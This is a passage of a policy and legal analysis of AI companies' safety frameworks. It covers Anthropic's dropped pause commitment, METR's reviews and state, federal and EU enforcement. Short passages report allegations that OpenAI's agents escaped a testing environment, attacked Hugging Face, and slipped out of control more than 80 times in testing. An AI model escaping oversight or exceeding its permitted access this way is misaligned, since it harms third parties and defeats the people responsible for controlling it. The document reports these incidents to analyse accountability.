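After the rewrite, critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was unconditional. Defenders could reply that the old policy had always contained an exception. Both are partly right, and how right each is depends on the version of the policy.

In version 1.0, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. No reasonable reader would have taken this to cover ordinary commercial competition. Version 2.0 widened the exception a great deal by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US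 government to regulate the danger. The commitment was in the opening lines, but this exception was in a footnote.

Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's old commitments were "conditional in principle". That is a fair description of the policy after October 2024, but it overstates how conditional the commitments were in the policy's first year, when the only exception was for a near-world-ending catastrophe.

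In 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise under its general power to amend the policy, not under the footnote's exception. The exception required a rival to be at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and in the rewritten policy Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful companies press on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had always reserved the power to amend and had always called the policy a living document, so the old text did allow it to drop the promise, but only because it could drop any part of the policy. The change was permanent and prompted by a forecast, whereas anyone who read the footnote closely would have expected a temporary relaxation, prompted by an identifiable rival and accompanied by an appeal to the government.

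Karnofsky acknowledged that giving up "implied unilateral commitments" to pause was the biggest change in version 3.0. Some critics object to the word "implied" because they think the commitment was stronger, and the opening lines of versions 2.1 and 2.2 support this view. Williams and Freund, who are broadly sympathetic to the rewrite, say many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic "failed to correct that impression".

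The impression was useful to Anthropic. Amodei writes that the company has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't say how many had the promise to pause in mind. Those who did had already accepted the job when Anthropic withdrew the promise, so even a candid explanation came too late to inform their decision.

### The threshold crossed in November 2026

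The new policy had its first serious test in the autumn, when METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

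The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, was more critical. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found that the report had understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had made the threshold for automated AI research harder to reach on 8 July, a week before the mid-July date that the review covers.

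METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's staff and data for its assessment. Its main finding, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cited earlier as thezvi, gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

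Readers could not check much of this, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern because faster rivals are part of the danger. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions existed, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knew roughly what was missing, which is better than undisclosed redactions, but still had to rely on METR's judgment.

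METR's figure did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Anthropic requires progress to reach double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI, while METR used a specific recent period as its baseline. METR's range was also 1.3 to 3, so the true increase could be well short of double. But Anthropic's definition covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, described the company as having activated part of its safety framework.

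Anthropic's declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold once doing so no longer risked halting its work, and it said so within days of METR's reports and just before selling shares to the public. The declaration also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had redefined the threshold so that it would never reach it. But if METR is right about July, the declaration came almost four months late, and only after outsiders had looked at the data.

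### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act on the intentions and values their developers want them to have. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

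Other measures suggest that Anthropic was serious. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making future ones more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and it is half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

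Anthropic had just met the threshold at which its two duties to delay can begin, but probably neither applied. The first applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Amodei had written that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, and hardly anyone in 2026 believed they all could. Amodei himself presented the delay as voluntary. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job includes interpreting the policy, had to resolve any doubt about how to read these duties.

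The old policy would have been much more demanding. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 already used a doubling of the pace of progress to define the upper AI research threshold. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to pause unless its security was good enough to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to make its models harder to steal, so it may well have fallen short of that standard in November. If so, it replaced a compulsory pause that would have lasted until it met a fixed standard with a voluntary one that ends when Anthropic is satisfied. It might have escaped the compulsory pause through the footnote about careless rivals, or by being slower to admit that it had crossed the threshold.

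If Anthropic had gone ahead with training in November, few people would have been in a position to object. The public would not have known that Anthropic was considering a delay. Employees who knew could have argued against going ahead, but they could not have reported a violation, because there was none. METR could have published its concerns, though Anthropic could have redacted confidential details. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review, but Anthropic would have needed the Trust's approval only if it had justified the decision by comparing itself with rivals. Only the board had the authority to tell management to wait.

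Public pressure may have contributed. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds better versions of itself. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that Anthropic intended its 14-day trial to address some of these concerns. But the critics wanted a ban, or at least a much longer wait, and Anthropic chose the form and length of its response.

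The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading in a share that had been on the market for less than two weeks is weak evidence, but it casts doubt on the assumption that shareholders will always resist a pause. Investors may have thought a short delay was worth accepting to reduce the risk of a disaster or a harsh law. They might react differently to a delay of a year.

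Amodei hopes to formalise these voluntary steps over time. When Anthropic updated the policy's web page on 2 December, two days after the announcement, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. Neither the delay nor the 14-day wait appears in that version, so Anthropic could shorten or abandon either without the board vote required to amend the policy.

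## Laws that make a company follow its own published framework

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has allowed the state to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. Developers still write these frameworks and can revise them, but they must follow the version in force.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 sets a very low floor. He says in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, and change it rather than violate it.

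### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Only large developers need a framework, meaning those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with no products yet could therefore train a larger model than any of its rivals without needing a framework.

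A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" make a voluntary text legally binding. The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

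The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects. Four of these are how it sets danger thresholds and tests for them, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews its tests and safeguards before releasing a model, and how it uses outside assessors. The others are industry standards, security against theft, incidents, internal governance, the risks of using models in-house, and how it revises the framework.

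The legislature specified which subjects a framework must cover but let each company decide what to say about them. A developer can't leave out outside assessment, but it could write, as OpenAI did in 2025, that it will use outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them. In an analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that developers would have to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks", so a developer could presumably comply by explaining that it does little to manage them.

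Companies could use SB 53 to bind themselves more tightly than they have so far. For example, a developer could promise in its framework to give the public 30 days' notice of any change. If it then changed the framework without that notice, it would be breaking its own framework, and the state could penalise it. The developer would also have to give 30 days' notice before deleting the notice rule itself.

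Three further duties concern what the public learns:

- By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a transparency report. This summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework.
- If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
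- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements that it made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

Each violation of SB 53 can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer or watchdog who spots a breach can only complain to that office. The law also protects some employees who report violations.

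These duties apply to safety frameworks, not to usage policies, charters or model behaviour documents. A developer must list the general restrictions on a model's use when it releases the model, but SB 53 would not require it to explain why it later deleted one, such as a ban on military customers.

### One deleted safeguard, day by day

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has promised in its framework not to release a model that can plan an attack on a power grid until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its filters. Its new model can plan such an attack, and the testers got past the filters in an afternoon. The table shows the steps the company takes to drop the promise and release the model.

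| Day | What the company does | Is it lawful under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers releasing the model under the existing framework | It may consider this, but the release would be a breach |
| 2 | Deletes the promise, following its own procedure for changes | Yes |
| 3 | Posts the new framework and releases the model, with a report admitting that testers got past the filters | Yes |
| 10 | Tells a journalist that the filters withstood outside testing | No, because the statement is false and the company knows it |
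| 32 | Publishes its justification for the change | Yes, on the last permitted day |
| 33 | Would still have published no justification, if it had missed day 32 | No |

The justification may therefore come 29 days after the release, when the model could already have millions of users. The legislature also set no standard for the justification. "We no longer consider this test necessary" would probably be enough if the company believed it. British companies often gave reasons of about that quality under their comply-or-explain rule.

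Whether the company could also withhold the new framework until day 32 is less clear. The 30-day limit applies to the modified text as well as the justification, which suggests that it could. But the company must comply with the framework it publishes, and until day 32 the public would see only the old one. The transparency report must cover the steps the company took under its framework, and would probably be misleading if it implied that the old promise still applied. A cautious company would post the new text before releasing the model.

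The company also makes the first judgement about whether a change is material. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the legislature did not define "material modification". Anthropic's footnote of May 2025 would be a good test, because it changed only a few words but removed a group of insiders from the potential thieves the company had to guard against. Lowering safeguards under a competitor clause would probably not count as a modification.

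A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales, for the smallest company that needs a framework. For the company in the example, it is 0.005%, or about 26 minutes. The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. The maximum would be $1 million if a release counted as one violation, but $365 million for a year if every day that the model stayed available counted as another. But a company that follows the lawful steps in the table owes nothing, so, as in the earlier cost model, a larger penalty would not have made the company keep its promise.

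### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it much closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It now has the same $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers will have to update their frameworks every year, or sooner after a material modification, according to *The RAISE Act* (2026), an article in a journal for technology lawyers.

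New York's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, will have broad power to make rules under the act as well as to enforce it. California gave no agency comparable power over what a framework contains. The department does not appear able to veto individual revisions, but it might be able to require advance notice of them or set a minimum level of detail. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

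The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. Because this basic duty is set by statute, developers cannot amend it. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers them one way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused but must still obey the act.

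Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories agree to give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of any framework update within five business days of confirming it. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The AI Office does not have to approve the update first, so the company in the example could still delete its promise and release its model the next day.

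The company would risk more in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% would be $600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But it would have to show that the remaining safeguards were inadequate, which is harder than showing that a company broke a specific promise.

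| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Must a regulator be told of a change? | No, but the company must publish it within 30 days | Not separately, as far as the main duties go, though the regulator can make rules | Yes, signatories must tell the AI Office within five business days |
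| Can a regulator reject a change? | No | Apparently not | Not in advance, but the Commission can act against the model |
| Is there a minimum that no revision can go below? | Ten subjects to cover, with no minimum standard of safety | Similar subjects, and the regulator may be able to add detail | The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

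The public sees less of the European process. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires public reports, whereas the AI Act requires companies to send comparable information directly to regulators. A European official may therefore learn of a weakened safeguard before anyone in California does, but a journalist in Brussels may have to rely on the company's public report in California.

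The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The amendment does not appear to have delayed the rules for general-purpose models.

A legal minimum can also become outdated, like OpenAI's old rule against tweet generators. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 on similar grounds, as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and then checks their claims.

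In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that SB 53 makes companies answerable for their own commitments, but objects that nobody systematically verifies whether they keep them. The group says the Attorney General has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and suspicion.

### Whether federal law will override the states

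Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the order aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. The administration would have to persuade a court that existing federal law overrides the statute, or persuade Congress to pass a law that does.

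Members of both parties in Congress have drafted the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The bill was still a discussion draft in December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress passed it in that form, California might be unable to penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework while training a model. Whether this left the public worse off would depend on what the federal framework required instead.

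Under a narrower exception that has attracted less attention, SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract obliged a company to supply a model that it had to withhold under its framework, the company could argue that California had no power to penalise it for supplying the model.

### Enforcement so far

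The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, described earlier, came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. If the watchdog was right that required protections were missing, the release was unlawful as well as a breach of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had written in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level.

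OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, because it read the framework as exempting models that could not work alone for long periods. Its Safety Advisory Group had agreed, based on indirect tests, that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this. But OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for working alone.

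OpenAI also described the framework's wording as "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode disagreed, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." If OpenAI only explained what its rule had always meant, it had no legal duty to do more, but if it narrowed the rule, it may have made a material modification, which would have required a revised framework and a justification.

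A vague rule gives the company that wrote it an advantage in a dispute over its meaning, because the Attorney General would have to convince a judge that the company's reading is wrong. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule. The law's exception for good faith applies only to statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still be in breach.

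The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. By early December, no penalty over the allegation had become public, nor had any other case brought mainly under SB 53. The office may have found nothing wrong or may still be investigating.

In July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but SB 53 did not cover the attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now regards this as a mistake. The law can easily miss a break-in that hurts nobody, because most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

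California took other routes. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state probably chose those laws because they let it ask a court to stop dangerous conduct, whereas SB 53 would only let it collect a penalty for a breach of the company's framework.

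The complaint also shows how hard it is to check whether a company follows its own rules. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet. But if a state with subpoena powers struggles to find out what happened, a watchdog comparing documents has little chance. SB 53 also doesn't cover internal policies unless they are part of the framework, so a company takes on less legal risk by keeping its stricter rules internal.

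### Whether enforceable frameworks become vaguer

If a law penalizes a company for breaking promises that the company wrote itself, the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer wording that is hard to violate. For example, "We will not release a model unless outside testers have failed to get past its filters" might become "we will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk". SB 53 could therefore lead companies to write frameworks that they always follow but that don't protect anyone.

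A proper test would score many frameworks for precision before and after January 2026, and compare them with those of developers that SB 53 does not cover. Nobody appears to have published such a test. A rougher one is to compare the frameworks of three large developers.

| Developer | Before 2026 | During 2026 | What an outsider can check now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, with an exception for careless rivals | Dropped that promise and committed to regular Risk Reports | Whether the reports appear on time |
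| OpenAI | Had a Preparedness Framework with some disputed wording | Kept it until at least September, and added a Frontier Governance Framework | Whether it explains material changes within 30 days |
| Meta | Promised to stop developing a model whose critical risk it could not reduce | Described risks in more detail but weakened its promise to pause | Whether it carries out the assessments it describes |

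As feared, Anthropic and Meta made weaker promises after SB 53 took effect. But a weak promise can still be precise. For example, anyone can check whether Anthropic has published its Risk Reports on time. OpenAI's newer framework defines severe harm using California's figures, so SB 53 probably made that framework more specific. The companies seem to have moved from promising results to promising procedures, which are easier to check and much easier to keep.

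SB 53 probably did not cause these revisions. Anthropic widened its exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and OpenAI replaced its fixed ceiling on risk in April 2025. Both changes came months before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic did not cite the California law as a reason for its 2026 rewrite. Legal liability may still have contributed, but three companies are too few to separate its effect from that of other pressures.

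There is clearer evidence that companies respond in another way, by splitting the framework in two. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and continued to describe the RSP as voluntary. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026. A company that does this can keep ambitious promises in the voluntary document without risking a fine whenever it falls short, which may be why some of those promises remain. But the state may then be unable to enforce them. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it could have argued that its legal framework had not changed.

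That argument might fail, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary documents seem to fit this description. The ban on misleading statements also applies to whatever a developer tells the public about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. The Attorney General could therefore try to hold a company to both texts, though the company would reply that it had clearly labelled one of them as its legal framework.

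California could also demand more detail. Ziosi and colleagues write that one of the choices the state must make in implementing SB 53 is how detailed frameworks should be. Without the power to make rules on this, the Attorney General would probably have to argue in court that a vague framework fails to describe the company's approach at all. New York's financial regulator may be able to write a stricter standard directly, and can start in January 2027.

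## Laws against misleading consumers and investors

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only what the developers of very large models say about catastrophic risk and their own frameworks. Older laws forbid any company to deceive its customers or shareholders, and they can also apply to usage policies, charters and model behaviour documents. Whoever brings a case under these laws has to show that the company said one thing and did another, and that the difference mattered to someone who bought its products or shares, but not that the promise was wise or that dropping it was dangerous.

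### What counts as deceiving a consumer

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, defined deception in a policy statement in 1983, and FTC (2016) restated the definition in a sentence. It has three elements:

1. The company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
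2. It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Its policy statement lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it has found deceptive, and some broken AI promises would fit that description. Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to schools and tells them that outside experts test every version for advice about self-harm. If it skips the tests for one version and keeps selling on the same terms, all three elements of deception are probably present.

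Safety frameworks are a harder case. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material, but someone choosing a chatbot to draft emails may not care how its developer would handle a model that could help make a biological weapon. Footnotes raise another difficulty. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used one for its exception for cases where rivals were careless. A critic could have cited the FTC's general position that small print does not cure a misleading headline. But the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular audience by how that audience would understand it, so the critic's argument is weaker if the policy was aimed at specialists in AI policy, who read footnotes.

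A company might also argue that its framework is a contribution to public debate rather than advertising, and that the First Amendment therefore protects it more strongly. Nike made this argument after an activist accused it of making false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. California's Supreme Court decided in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own business to people who might buy its shoes. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

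The FTC can order a company to stop deceiving people, but usually cannot fine the company for a first offence under Section 5. In 2021 the US Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of recovering consumers' money. State attorneys general often have stronger powers under their own consumer protection laws. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, a four-hundredth of the maximum under SB 53, but a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 per violation, against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

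### Data that people handed over under an old promise

Privacy policies are the closest precedent for AI principles. Companies wrote them to reassure people, reserved the right to change them, and often wanted to change them once their customers' data became valuable.

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised on its website not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting this information to marketers, including the age range and sex of customers' children. That June it rewrote the policy to allow this, and it kept renting out information it had collected under the old policy.

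In 2004 the FTC brought three charges against Gateway. The first two alleged that it had deceived customers by renting out their information while the promise was in force, and by not telling them about the new policy as it had said it would. The third alleged that it had acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information collected under the old one. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Gateway's customers could not avoid the harm because they had already handed over the information.

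Gateway settled. It agreed to get customers' express consent before applying any material policy change to data it already held, and it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The FTC has relied on the same principle since. In February 2024, its staff warned AI companies in non-binding guidance that it could be unfair or deceptive to start training models on customers' data and disclose this only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms.

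Gateway could still change its policy for new customers. The old promise remained binding only for what customers had given while relying on it. Applying this principle to AI means asking what people have given a developer in reliance on its published principles, and whether they can get it back. The table lists some possibilities. No court appears to have ruled on any of them.

| Who relied on the promise | What the company promised | What they gave | Would the Gateway principle help? |
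|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot user | Not to train on private chats | The chats | Very probably |
| A school | To keep filters for children | A year's fee in advance | Perhaps, until the year ends |
| A software firm | To keep certain safeguards | Months of work on a product built around the model | Doubtful, though its contract might |
| A safety researcher | To pause if safeguards fell short | Other job offers | Hardly, because the researcher was not a customer |
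| A member of the public | Not to release a model that helps make weapons | Nothing | No |

A pause commitment is meant to protect people who bought nothing from the developer and handed nothing over to it, so a law based on transactions gives them little basis for a complaint.

Another candidate is the model itself. If a developer trained a model while promising certain safeguards, it could be required to keep them for that model and apply its new rules only to later ones. This would stop a company from training a dangerous model under strict rules and releasing it under loose ones. But the FTC protected Gateway's customers because the information came from them, and the public does not supply a model in the same sense, even if people's writing was used to train it.

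### The states' cases against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Most of their allegations are about harm to users. The states say that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others.

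Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes announced the suit in a press release titled *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The states will probably have some difficulty with the word "adequate", because OpenAI does test its models. They need to point to statements that would have led a reasonable user to expect more or better testing than took place.

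The states suing OpenAI want it to adopt strong safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). Laws of this kind generally let a state seek both court orders and money. In Arizona, for example, a court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual chats. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version. The states doubt that the newer version is much safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. Better safeguards would not make an earlier false statement true, but they might persuade a judge that there was less need for a court order.

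OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." That is a reasonable view about safeguards, but it is a weak answer to a charge of deception, because a company can stop making misleading statements without waiting for its rivals.

California's separate suit of 16 November is more specific about how OpenAI's conduct differed from its public statements. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July, hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs over the previous weeks that agents had escaped the testing environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it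 days later. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes the suit as partly about deceptive safety claims.

A court can check a claim of constant oversight against logs and staff records far more easily than it can decide whether testing was "adequate". California still has to show exactly what OpenAI said and that its words were likely to deceive the public.

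No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these nine cases by early December. A settlement could still create an enforceable limit. In August, Meta settled claims by nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram by agreeing to pay $18 billion and adopt stronger safety measures. If OpenAI settled on similar terms, it would have a legal obligation to the states to maintain safeguards, which its management could not remove by revising its published principles.

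### Why investors cannot sue over a value

Separate laws protect investors from deception. Under the main federal rule, investors must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that they lost money as a result. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The usual test is whether the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

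Courts have decided that many statements of corporate values are too general to support a claim that investors were misled. Hewlett-Packard had promoted its code of conduct after an earlier scandal, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly stood behind it. In 2010 Hurd resigned after the company found that he had broken the code, partly by filing inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell and a pension fund sued. In 2017 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the claim. It reasoned that a code of conduct is aspirational, since it sets out how people should behave and doesn't guarantee that they will. The court was also concerned that a ruling for the fund could turn almost any misconduct at a company with a code into securities fraud.

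In 2019 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled similarly in a case against Cigna, a health insurer. Cigna had written about the importance of integrity in its code of ethics, and about its policies for complying with the rules of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, in its annual reports. Regulators then barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans for serious compliance failures. The court called the statements in the code "a textbook example of puffery". It found those in the annual reports too tentative and generic to rely on, partly because Cigna had also stressed how complicated the rules were.

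Investors have had more success suing over more specific statements about safety. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's claims about its safety record, which included injury figures. A federal judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

An AI developer would risk little by writing that it is committed to building AI responsibly. It would risk much more by falsely writing that outside testers spent two weeks on a model. A promise such as "we will not release a model without these safeguards" carries a risk between the two. It is specific, but because it concerns the future, it is false when made only if the company does not intend to keep it or knows that it can't. Investors would need internal messages or a witness to prove either.

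The Hewlett-Packard decision may also help developers, because it rested partly on the fact that securities regulators expect public companies to publish a code of conduct. SB 53 now requires developers to publish safety frameworks, so they could argue that a framework is a legal requirement and not a claim meant to attract investors. The argument would be weaker than Hewlett-Packard's, because a framework under SB 53 is binding rather than aspirational.

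### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 made its statements about safety riskier for the company. Buyers can sue over a material misstatement in the registration document for a public offering without proving that the company knew it was false. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each. If such a misstatement about safety came to light and the price fell to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce this amount by showing that part of the fall had other causes, but the penalties under SB 53 would still be negligible by comparison.

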